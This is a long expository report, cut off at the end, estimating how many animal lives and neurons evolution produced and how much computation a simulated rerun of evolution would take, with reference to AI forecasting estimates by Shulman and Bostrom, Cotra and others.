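# How many lives and how much computation it would take to rerun biological evolution

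## What it means to rerun evolution, and why people have estimated the cost

A rerun of evolution is a computer simulation in which organisms vary, compete and reproduce until something like human intelligence appears. Nobody has carried one out, but several people have estimated how many organisms, neurons and computing operations it would take. Most of them wanted to know how hard it would be to build a machine as intelligent as a human. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so the amount of work needed to repeat the process looks like evidence about how hard the problem is.

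### Evolution as a search

Organisms differ partly because copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes give them different DNA. Some of these differences affect how long an organism lives and how many offspring it leaves. Offspring resemble their parents, so natural selection makes the variants that leave more offspring more common, and the next round of variation starts from them.

Computer scientists have imitated this procedure since the 1950s with evolutionary algorithms. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one (the fitness evaluation), copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, divides the field into genetic algorithms and genetic programming. Genetic algorithms look for a good answer to one instance of a problem, such as the shortest route between some towns. Genetic programming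 tries to evolve a program that solves a whole class of problems.

Such a search can take a great many generations to produce even a tiny result. Yampolskiy cites a system by Becker and Gottschlich that needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", followed by some stray characters, and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". That is about 1,060 times as many generations for 15 more characters. Guessing strings of letters and spaces at random would have become about 10^21 times harder (own calculation). The number of generations grew far less than that because a half-right string scored better than a wrong one, so it survived and could be improved.

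In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec explained why building in stages takes far fewer trials than testing every possible design. The number of trials needed to test every arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. With twelve parts and ten options for each, there are 10^12 arrangements. A designer who can instead perfect a subassembly of three parts, keep it and move on needs four stages of 1,000 trials, or 4,000 in all (own calculation). The product will probably be less efficient than the best possible one, but it exists much sooner. Moravec pointed out that life grew in the same way, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. The saving depends on each stage being useful by itself, and the largest unknown in the subject is how far that holds on the way to human intelligence.

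### What a simulation has to compute

An animal's life is its fitness evaluation. It may or may not find food, escape predators and breed, and nobody has to compute the physics of its body and surroundings. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, remark that evolution had a realistic physical world "for free". A simulation needs computation for every trial, including the failures, which are nearly all of them.

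Fitness evaluation is typically the step of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, while copying a genome with a few random changes takes almost none. If the aim is intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom think, the evaluation plausibly has to include a simulated brain that develops, learns and thinks. Most estimates therefore count neurons as well as organisms.

Rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the environment that neurons respond to. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Training it requires a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes very little computation, but simulating a forest or a sea floor might take a great deal, depending on how much of its detail matters.

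### The units and the arithmetic

The standing population is the number of organisms alive at one moment. The lives ever lived are all the organisms that existed over a whole period, and their number is roughly the standing population multiplied by the length of the period and divided by the average lifespan. Suppose a pond always holds 1,000 water fleas, each of which lives 50 days. Over ten years the population turns over 73 times, so 73,000 water fleas have lived (own calculation). A species with a tenth of the lifespan and the same standing population would produce ten times as many lives over the same period. Over hundreds of millions of years, the number of lives ever lived exceeds the standing population by many powers of ten.

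Computation is likewise measured as a total and a rate. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra calculates that if a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person needs about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the brain performs about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time.

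Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting. To perform those 10^24 FLOP in one year, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, a computer would need to run at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s (own calculation). Shulman and Bostrom give their result as the speed of a machine that would finish in a year, while Cotra gives hers as a total, so the two can't be compared without this conversion. For the same job, the speed in FLOP/s is a number more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) smaller than the total in FLOP.

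When adding up groups of animals, an estimator can ignore all but the one or two that contribute most. For example, adding 10^24 to 10^25 gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is still 10^25 to the nearest power of ten. But when an estimator multiplies numbers together, their errors multiply too. If four numbers are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 10,000, although independent errors partly cancel and a factor of 100 is more typical (own calculation).

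Another unit is the neuron-second, which is one neuron active for one second. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, so a fly that lives for ten days, a little under 10^6 seconds, uses nearly 10^11 neuron-seconds (own calculation). Multiplying this by the FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one second gives the FLOP needed to simulate the fly's neurons over its lifetime.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

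Writers on the subject often don't distinguish how much computation evolution performed from how much a simulation would need to reach a similar result.

Estimates of how much computation evolution took depend on what counts as an operation. Cotra counted the activity of nervous systems and got about 10^41 FLOP. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, counted chemistry. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures some 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight, and a bond takes roughly 0.1 to 1 electron volt, which gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life on Earth. Over four billion years, that comes to between 10^50 and 10^52. Their period is about thirteen times as long as Cotra's, which explains roughly one order of magnitude of the gap (own calculation). The other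 eight to ten orders come from the different definition of an operation.

Estimates for a single organ show the same spread. Lloyd and Reilly put the human brain at about 10^19 operations per second if each neurotransmitter molecule that binds at a synapse counts as one operation, 10^15 to 10^18 if each firing of a neuron or synapse counts as one, and a few trillion if only the information in the trains of nerve impulses counts. These figures count different things, and we would need a theory of which ones matter for intelligence to choose between the figures.

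A simulation could need more computation than any of these estimates because, as Sempere objects, it may also have to simulate the organisms' surroundings. It could need less because most selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the chemistry by which cells handle energy, which an electrically powered machine does not need. They do not estimate the reduction, but allow that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A simulation that starts with simpler organisms must also run longer. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes starting with a digital counterpart of early multicellular life, as a compromise between computing time and the amount that programmers must design by hand.

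Cotra's evolution anchor uses evolution's computation to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI. It explicitly assumes that human-designed architectures and optimisation algorithms will be about as efficient as natural selection. Sempere read the figure of 10^41 FLOP as the computation needed for an actual rerun and found it too low. His friend Misha Yagudin replied that the report may not be about simulating all of evolution. Both have a point. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which a literal rerun would have to include. A comparison of the efficiency of two search methods doesn't need to include it, but that comparison rests entirely on the assumption that the two are comparable.

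### Who asked, and what they wanted to know

In 1976 Moravec blamed the slow progress of artificial intelligence on computers that were 100,000 to a million times too slow. To encourage his colleagues, he cited evolution as proof that artificial intelligence was within reach. He reasoned that if nature contains a device, designing something as good cannot be impossibly hard. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anybody built an aeroplane.

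The comparison with flight can also support the opposite conclusion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes the objection that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so engineers might also have to breed their machines through repeated crashes. Taken literally, those figures imply at least 10^18 lives (own calculation). Aeroplane designers did not need to do this, which is a good reply to the objection about flight. Whether the same reply works for minds depends on how well people understand what they are building.

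The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, then people can produce it before long, by which he meant within centuries. He added that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to exclude divine help and extraordinary luck. He listed possible objections, including that the history might be too complex to duplicate. He thought artificial evolution was only one of several possible routes, and since he believed the bottleneck was software, he had no need to estimate how much computation it would take.

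After hearing an earlier talk by Chalmers, Massimo Pigliucci complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers had blurred together natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The complaint does not refute Chalmers's argument, but the distinctions affect how much computation a rerun would take. A programmer who chooses the fitness function can, like a breeder, select for the desired trait and skip most of the trials that natural selection spent on other things.

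Shulman and Bostrom then separated two arguments that had been travelling under one name. Their *argument from problem difficulty* runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then engineers can build a machine of human-level intelligence without extreme difficulty.
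4. If engineers can do that, they probably will before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long, by one method or another. "Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, a planet needs extreme luck to do so, with odds of perhaps 1 in 10^1000.

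Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our ancestry. The conclusion is that people will then be able to obtain human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

Both arguments depend on premise 2, which is harder to defend than it looks, since every civilisation that evolved will find that it evolved, however unlikely that was. Their other weak points differ. Premise 3 needs some independent reason to trust engineers, and a reader who trusts them enough does not need evolution in the argument, because engineers might then solve even problems that defeat blind search. The hardware claim can be checked with calculations. Shulman and Bostrom did this and judged the required computing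 power out of reach even after another century of steady progress, unless cleverer search saved an enormous amount. Yampolskiy later quoted their hardware premise in a list of hopeful statements about evolutionary algorithms, although they had set it out to examine it and ended up doubting it.

Cotra, by contrast, wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Working with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, she used six biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and asked when somebody would be able to afford it. The comparison with evolution gave the largest estimate. She was sceptical of it as a central estimate, but it appealed to readers as an upper limit. Sempere, for example, wrote that using as much computation as evolution did would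 have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey of what people deferred to on AI timelines, in which Cotra's report was the second most common answer.

Simulated evolution also concerns writers who worry about future suffering. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, warns that the future may contain an astronomical number of sentient beings, many with lives dominated by severe suffering. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, names simulated evolution as one possible source. He imagines an advanced civilisation that already has AI and reruns evolution on many kinds of imaginary planet to work out what sorts of aliens might exist. He notes that most wild animals die painfully, soon after birth, and that faithful copies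 of them would do the same. A total in FLOP is not enough to estimate this suffering, because the same amount of computation can simulate a few long lives with large brains or a vast number of short lives with small brains.

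## How many organisms have lived

Most counts of the lives ever lived start from biologists' estimates of how many organisms of each kind are alive now, because nobody can observe past organisms directly.

### How many are alive now

Nearly all living things are prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), which are single cells without a nucleus. The BioNumbers database entry *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth* gives about 10^30 of them, and Shulman and Bostrom used 4 to 6 × 10^30. Both figures draw on a 1998 census by Whitman and two colleagues. Most of the cells live deep underground. In a 2018 inventory of the world's organisms, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that about 10^30 bacteria live deep below the land surface, and only about 10^29 each in soil and in sea water. Brian Tomasik reproduces the inventory on his website, Reducing Suffering.

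The most numerous animals are nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil, in sediment and inside other organisms. Johan van den Hoogen of ETH Zürich led a global survey of them in 2019. It drew on more than 6,750 samples from every continent and every biome (habitat type, such as desert or boreal forest), according to *Plant signals differentially affect rhizosphere nematode populations*. The survey estimated that the world's surface soils contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*). Together they weigh about 0.3 gigatonnes, or less than a millionth of a gram each (own calculation). The resulting database lacks a significant amount of tropical data, according to Braley and Wang (2024) in *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for soil nematode abundance*.

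Estimates of the number of living nematodes, including those in the sea, run from 10^20 to 10^22. The top figure comes from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, which gave no source. Tomasik also quotes two 2017 estimates by Ray. One is 2.5 × 10^21 for the whole surface of the Earth, including the sea floor, or about 5 million nematodes per square metre. The other, from 128 studies of the sea floor at different depths, is 9 × 10^19 microscopic animals, mostly nematodes, or about 250,000 per square metre (own calculations). The larger estimate thus seems to be based on a sea floor as densely populated as good soil. Adding the numbers measured on the sea floor to those measured in soils gives about 5 × 10^20 (own calculation), the figure used in the calculations below.

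Most writers repeat an estimate of 10^19 insects, which Shulman and Bostrom took from a 1952 publication by Sabrosky. A few years later, C. B. Williams explained how one could get such a figure. Researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, extracted insects from the soil, and their count rose from 20 million per acre to between 200 and 400 million as their technique improved. Williams multiplied this by the Earth's land area and got 8 × 10^18. Because so much land is too cold for insects, he settled on a working figure of 10^18, with a range from 10^17 to 10^19. Tomasik thinks Williams's count included springtails, which zoologists no longer class as insects, and probably mites, which never were.

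A much larger body of data now supports the total, but not the description of the animals counted. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) compiles about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. It multiplies the average density of animals in each biome, from about 1,000 per square metre in deserts to about 200,000 in boreal forests, by the biome's area. The result is 10^19 soil arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans), give or take a factor of two. Mites and springtails make up more than 95% of them. That leaves fewer than 5 × 10^17 other soil arthropods (own calculation), including about 5 × 10^16 ants. Arthropods above ground are larger and sparser, and add little to the total.

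The figure of 10^19 that Shulman and Bostrom use to calculate their neuron total is a fair count of land arthropods, but it is at least twenty times too high for insects. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their own figure may be biased, because researchers tend to sample in seasons when arthropods are plentiful, and mostly in rich countries.

Marine arthropods are even harder to count. Tomasik cites an estimate of about 10^18 copepods, the small crustaceans that dominate animal plankton. Bar-On et al. estimate that there are 10^20 marine arthropods.

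Vertebrates are rarer by many orders of magnitude. Bar-On's inventory lists 10^15 fish, while Live Science's *How many animals have ever existed on Earth?* gives 3.5 × 10^12. The higher figure looks more likely, since one article that Tomasik cites gives an estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 for bristlemouths, which are just one kind of small fish. Gaston and Blackburn estimated in 1997 that there were 200 to 400 billion birds. For mammals, Live Science gives about 130 billion and Tomasik gives 10^11 to 10^12, but Venkateshan K argued in 2019 that there might be only 25 billion wild mammals, because people tend to study animals where they are common, which inflates estimates.

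Tomasik estimated that there are 10^11 to 10^14 each of reptiles and amphibians by multiplying densities from small plots of tropical forest by the area of the tropics. There are 8 billion humans, and Shulman and Bostrom say there were fewer than 10 million before farming.

### One extinct species

The calculation for the pond of water fleas is N × T / L, where N is the standing population, T the duration and L the average lifespan. For an extinct species, researchers have to estimate all three numbers from fossils and living relatives, as the palaeontologist Charles Marshall and his students did for *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

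*Absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (Marshall et al., 2021) estimates the density of *T. rex* using Damuth's law, the regularity that heavier species have fewer members per square kilometre. An average adult weighed about 5,200 kilograms. Assuming energy needs halfway between a lion's and a Komodo dragon's, the paper calculates a density of about one animal per 100 square kilometres. According to the University of California, Berkeley's account of the work, *How many T. rexes were there?* (2021), the species ranged over about 2.3 million square kilometres, so some 20,000 adults were alive at once. It lasted roughly 2.5 million years, and a generation took about 19 years, so there were about 127,000 generations and a total of about 2.5 billion adults.

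The 95% range runs from 1,300 to 328,000 for the standing population, and from 140 million to 42 billion for the total, a factor of 300. Most of this uncertainty comes from Damuth's law, because living species of the same weight differ so much in population density, and very little comes from the fossils. Hyenas, for example, live at 50 times the density of jaguars, although the two are about the same size.

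Marshall and his colleagues divided the species' duration by the length of a generation, which is the average age of a parent. To count adults, one should instead divide by the average time an animal lives after reaching maturity. Eva Griebeler, a biologist at Mainz, calculated from their survival figures that a *T. rex* reaching maturity at 15 could expect to live only about 6.5 more years. If the 20,000 adults alive at any time were replaced at that rate, about 7 billion adults would have lived in total (own calculation). This is well within the published range, but about three times the total that Marshall's team got from the same population estimate and fossils.

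### Deaths in infancy

Marshall's team left out juveniles, partly because they are scarce among the fossils and partly because they may have lived apart from adults and hunted different prey. Including juveniles changes the total far more than the choice between generation length and adult lifespan does.

Griebeler (2023), in *Vital statistics, absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex*, objected to the survival curve in the Marshall model, in which nearly 80% of newborns lived to age 15. With survival that high and a stable population, the model implies that each mature female laid only about 0.2 eggs a year, and one to three in her lifetime. Fossil clutches of other theropods, the dinosaur group that includes *T. rex*, commonly hold 12 to 30 eggs.

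She therefore worked from the yearly egg numbers of living birds and reptiles instead. She scaled them up to the weight of a *T. rex* (about 53 eggs a year if it laid like a bird, 209 if it laid like a reptile) and calculated how many young must have died for the population to stay level. In her model, between 0.1% and 1% of hatchlings reached maturity, and a newborn could expect to live one to four years, compared with 19 in Marshall's. Her total of 1.7 billion is close to Marshall's because she also based it on the density of adults. But if 1.7 billion animals reached maturity, and they were 0.1% to 1% of all hatchlings, there were between 170 billion and 1.7 trillion hatchlings (own calculation).

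The same thing happens in any species that lays many eggs. Tomasik says that a female dust mite lives at most 70 days and lays 60 to 100 eggs. In a stable population, an average of two of them survive to breed. Suppose she lays 80 eggs, 78 of the young die at five days old, and the other two live for 60 days. The average lifespan is then 6.4 days, and an estimate that assumed a lifespan of 60 days would miss about nine-tenths of the lives (own calculation).

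The census has to cover the same ages as the lifespan figure, though. In this example, three-quarters of the mites alive at any moment are young ones that will never breed. Counting only the other quarter and dividing by 6.4 days would give a quarter of the right answer (own calculation). This is a problem for fish, because estimates of fish numbers may leave out many or all of the larvae. If a typical female laid 1,000 eggs in her life, there would be 500 eggs for every fish that grew up, and the number of fish lives would depend almost entirely on whether an egg or a day-old larva counts as a life.

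### Lives by group

The table applies the formula to the main groups of animals. The populations are rounded from the censuses above and treated as constant over each group's whole history. The durations are round figures for how long each group has existed, and the lifespans are guesses at the average for animals that survive their first days (this report's assumptions). The totals are this report's own calculations.

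| Group | Standing population | Duration (years) | Average lifespan (years) | Lives ever lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 5 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^8 | 0.1 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 5 × 10^8 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Land arthropods, mostly mites and springtails | 10^19 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.1 | 4 × 10^28 |
| Insects alone (upper limit) | 5 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.1 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 5 × 10^8 | 1 | 5 × 10^23 |
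| Land vertebrates | 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^8 | 1 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Hominins before farming | 10^6 | 6 × 10^6 | 20 | 3 × 10^11 |

Hominins are the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. The number alive at any one time is a guess, but Shulman and Bostrom put it at 10 million at most. Even at that maximum, 3 × 10^12 hominins would have lived before farming, which is fewer than the number of fish alive today if Bar-On's figure is right.

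Nematodes make up more than four-fifths of all the animals that have ever lived, so their number is a good approximation of the total. Their lifespan is the least certain input, but food limits how short it can be. Bar-On and his co-authors estimate that all living nematodes contain 0.02 gigatonnes of carbon. If nematodes were replaced every five weeks, as in the table, they would have to build about 0.2 gigatonnes of carbon into new tissue each year, a thousandth of the 200 gigatonnes that plants and microbes take up. If they lived only one day, they would have to turn nearly 4% of that carbon into their own bodies (own calculation), which is hard to believe because they share it with every other animal and with fungi and bacteria.

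The average lifespan could still be very short if most animals died as hatchlings, which weigh little. If the average is between a day and a year, the total number of lives is between about 3 × 10^29 and 10^32.

Counting neurons would change the ranking, since a nematode may have only a few hundred of them.

### Published totals

Three published totals cover much larger parts of the history of life, and each of them counts something different.

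Live Science estimated that about 4.5 × 10^27 animals have ever lived. Its journalist Joanna Thompson started from an estimate by the biogeographer Camilo Mora and his colleagues that 7.7 million animal species exist today, about half of them insects. Palaeontologists usually assume that 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and she multiplied today's number by about 100 to include them. This gave 385 million insect species in all of history, which she multiplied by the 10^19 insects alive now to get 3.85 × 10^27 insects. Other animals make up the rest of the total.

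The first multiplication uses the wrong factor. If 99.9% of species are extinct, one in a thousand is alive, so the factor should be 1,000. The second multiplication is a more serious mistake. It multiplies the 10^19 insects alive now by the number of species, as if every insect species in history had had 10^19 members, but those insects belong to all the living species together. Dividing them among 3.85 million species gives about 2.6 × 10^12 insects per species. Multiplying that by 385 million species gives 10^21, the number of insects there would have been if every species had lasted one generation (own calculation). Counting lives would also require multiplying by the number of generations a species lasts, but the Live Science calculation includes neither how long a species lasts nor how long an insect lives.

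Its answer is still only about ten times lower than the turnover formula's, which is 4 × 10^28 for the same 10^19 insects, 400 million years and a lifespan of five weeks. The two are this close because the number of insect species Thompson used (385 million) happens to be within a factor of about ten of the number of times the insect population has replaced itself (4 billion). If insects lived for ten years, the right answer would fall a hundredfold, but Thompson's would stay the same (own calculations).

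*How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, by the geologist Peter Crockford and his colleagues, estimates that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever existed. The calculation starts from primary production, the carbon that organisms take from air and water to build their bodies. Past levels of production left a trace in the oxygen isotopes of sulphate in ancient salt deposits. From this and other evidence, the team worked out that about 10^20 tonnes of carbon have passed through primary production since life began, roughly 100 times as much carbon as the Earth contains. To get the number of cells, they applied today's ratio of cells to production to the past.

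If 10^30 cells have been alive at any time over 3.8 billion years, a total of 10^39 to 10^40 cells implies that a cell exists for between five months and four years on average (own calculation). That would be very long for bacteria in warm, sunlit water, but it is more plausible as an average over all cells, since most of them are underground. McMahon and Parnell, in *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass*, describe the organisms there as having low productivity and slow turnover. If the balance between surface and deep life was different in the past, the ratio of cells to production measured today would give the wrong total number of cells.

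Single-celled microbes outnumber other organisms by so much that Crockford treats the cells of larger organisms as a minor complication, so the cell count is close to a count of organisms. It is about a billion times the number of animals in the table (own calculation). However, a cell that divides does not die as a worm does, and whether the two resulting cells count as two new lives is partly a matter of definition.

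Shulman and Bostrom cite physicist Eric Baum's *What is Thought?* (2004) for a very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, describes the book as an attempt to explain how computer science can account for what goes on in a brain. Baum's estimate is the least precise of the totals and the most widely repeated in discussions of artificial intelligence.

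Baum needed the number only to show that evolution can't have found its designs by trying every possible genome, and a rough estimate is enough for that. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 letters has about 10^30 possible versions and one of 66 letters has about 10^40. Even if every creature in Baum's range had tested a different version, evolution could have tried every version of a stretch only 50 to 66 letters long (own calculation). A single gene is usually hundreds or thousands of letters long.

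A range of ten orders of magnitude is nearly useless for estimating how much computation a simulation would need until one knows which organisms it covers. Its lower end is close to the number of animals in the table, and its upper end is Crockford's upper figure for cells. An estimate for rerunning the evolution of nervous systems would start near the lower end, and only a rerun that began with the first cells would need the upper end.

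### Whether the present can stand for the past

Every row of the table assumes that the group's population has always been the same size as it is today. There is little evidence for this, especially for earlier periods. *The chitin raft hypothesis for the colonization of the open ocean* explains that geochemical traces and fossils become sparser and more ambiguous further back in time, which makes estimates of primary production less certain.

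According to *The coupling of Phanerozoic continental weathering and marine phosphorus cycle*, the Earth has remained habitable for animals for the past 540 million years, with no glaciation of the whole planet. Oxygen may have been at only 10% to 40% of today's level at the start of this period. It reached about the modern level by the late Palaeozoic and has varied little for 250 million years. Because early animals had less oxygen, and low oxygen was at times widespread in the oceans, the sea floor may have held fewer animals than it does now.

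The land changed more. McMahon and Parnell argue that until about 400 million years ago, before land plants had built up their present mass, there was relatively little living matter at the surface, although it was productive and turned over fast. Most nematodes now live in soil, and modern kinds of soil could not have formed without plants. If soil nematodes existed only for the last 400 million years and sea-floor nematodes for all 600 million, the total number of nematode lives is 2.3 × 10^30 instead of 3.2 × 10^30 (own calculation). This difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty about lifespan.

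Mass extinctions matter even less. If five of them each killed 90% of all animals, and numbers stayed that low for 10 million years each time before recovering, the number of animals that lived over 540 million years would fall by about 8% (own calculation). These assumptions are deliberately severe.

A persistent error would matter more, since the total is proportional to the average population. If past seas and soils typically held a tenth as many nematodes as today's, the count falls by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured past nematode numbers, because animals so small and soft rarely leave fossils. Crockford's approach could in principle check them by tying animal numbers to the carbon available to feed them, but his team calibrated its ratio for all kinds of cells together.

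For large animals the bias probably goes the other way, toward undercounting. In Bar-On's inventory, humans and their livestock contain more than 20 times as much carbon as all wild mammals (own calculation from its figures), so the wild mammals alive today are a poor guide to how many there were before farming. Even if land vertebrates had been a thousand times as numerous as the table assumes, they would still account for about one animal life in a million.

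## The neurons of evolutionary history and the cost of simulating them

A typical nematode has about 300 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, so the number of lives is a poor guide to how much computation a rerun would need. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead, since testing a candidate would probably require simulating its brain.

The estimate multiplies three numbers: how many neurons are alive at any one time, how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron, and how much faster than real life the simulation has to run.

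### From insects to 10^25 neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which they took to make up most of the mass of land animals. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they gave all 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied this by ten to account for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, and reached 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all, which is less than a ten-millionth of the total.

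They assumed this number of neurons stayed constant for a billion years, which is also an overestimate because nervous systems have not existed for that long. They started with nervous systems instead of the first cells, following the AI researcher Shane Legg's argument that the key insights for AI lie in how nervous systems are built. Baum had argued that some of the relevant developments came earlier, because the way a genome is organised is itself valuable to an evolutionary search. A count of neurons leaves out those developments because those early organisms had no neurons.

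Shulman and Bostrom wanted the whole history to fit into one year of computer time, so the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than real time. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes as much computation as simulating 10^34 neurons in real time (own calculation).

### What it costs to simulate one neuron

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive at junctions called synapses and push the voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses with other neurons. A program can simulate this process at different levels of detail, and Shulman and Bostrom give the computing power required for four of them. They took these figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of the requirements for emulating a whole human brain.

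An extremely simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. It treats the neuron as a single point with one voltage, adds up the incoming signals, and produces a spike when the voltage passes a threshold. That is about one operation per millisecond of simulated time (own calculation).

Simulating a neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, or 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond (own calculation). Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It calculates how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes, and how much sodium and potassium flows through them. Spikes result from these currents, not from a rule that makes the neuron fire at a threshold.

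In both models, the whole neuron has a single voltage. Real neurons have long, branching dendrites that receive most of the signals, and the voltage differs from one branch to another. A multi-compartment model therefore divides the neuron into many short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current between neighbouring segments. This takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, or about 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

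The models that need the least computation use units that each track something like the average activity of a group of neurons. They take 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple model. If one unit takes as much computation as one simple neuron, it has to represent 100 to 1,000 neurons (own calculation). That might be reasonable for part of a mammal's brain, but the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, so one or a few units would have to represent its whole nervous system. The estimate of 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron is therefore doubtful for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth.

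### Redoing the arithmetic

The table multiplies each estimate of the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron by 10^34, the equivalent number of neurons running at normal speed. The last column multiplies the resulting speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year to give the total computation. All the figures in the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
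|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple model | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but their stated inputs give 10^34 to 10^44, so their lower end is a thousand times too low. They did not show their intermediate steps, so the cause of the error is a guess, but taking off three orders of magnitude for the group models without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOP/s of the simple model gives 10^31 (own calculation).

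Bostrom repeated the range of 10^31 to 10^44 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a box about what it would take to rerun evolution. He used the same inputs but compared the result with China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer instead of Japan's older K computer.

A second, smaller problem is that a later passage of the paper describes the same range as the number of neural computations performed in our evolutionary past, when it is the speed needed for a one-year run. The total is about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP with the corrected lower end, but would start at 3 × 10^38 with the printed one. The corrected minimum is within a factor of about three of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

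Snyder-Beattie and Dewey, two Oxford researchers, one of them at Bostrom's institute, published their own version of the calculation in *what is superintelligence?* (2014). They used the same 10^25 neurons and billion years, and assumed that simulating a neuron takes about 10^6 calculations per second, close to the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. They got 10^39 calculations per second, but their inputs give 10^40. They rounded down twice, once when converting the figure for each neuron into calculations per year and again when converting the total back into calculations per second (own calculation). The difference is small compared with the error at the lower end of the original range, and their result supports the Hodgkin–Huxley row of the table.

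The error at the lower end affects how feasible a rerun appears. In a comment on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Bostrom's range as 10^30 to 10^40 "FLOPS-years". One FLOPS-year is the work that a machine running at one FLOP/s does in a year. He estimated that a $500 billion project could pay for about 10^20 of them, which left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. With a lower end of 10^34, the smallest gap would have been 14 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

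### Newer counts of neurons

Rosenberg and her colleagues found that most of the 10^19 "insects" are mites and springtails, which are much smaller than fruit flies, so the neuron count ought to be lower. It also ought to include nematodes, which Shulman and Bostrom did not mention.

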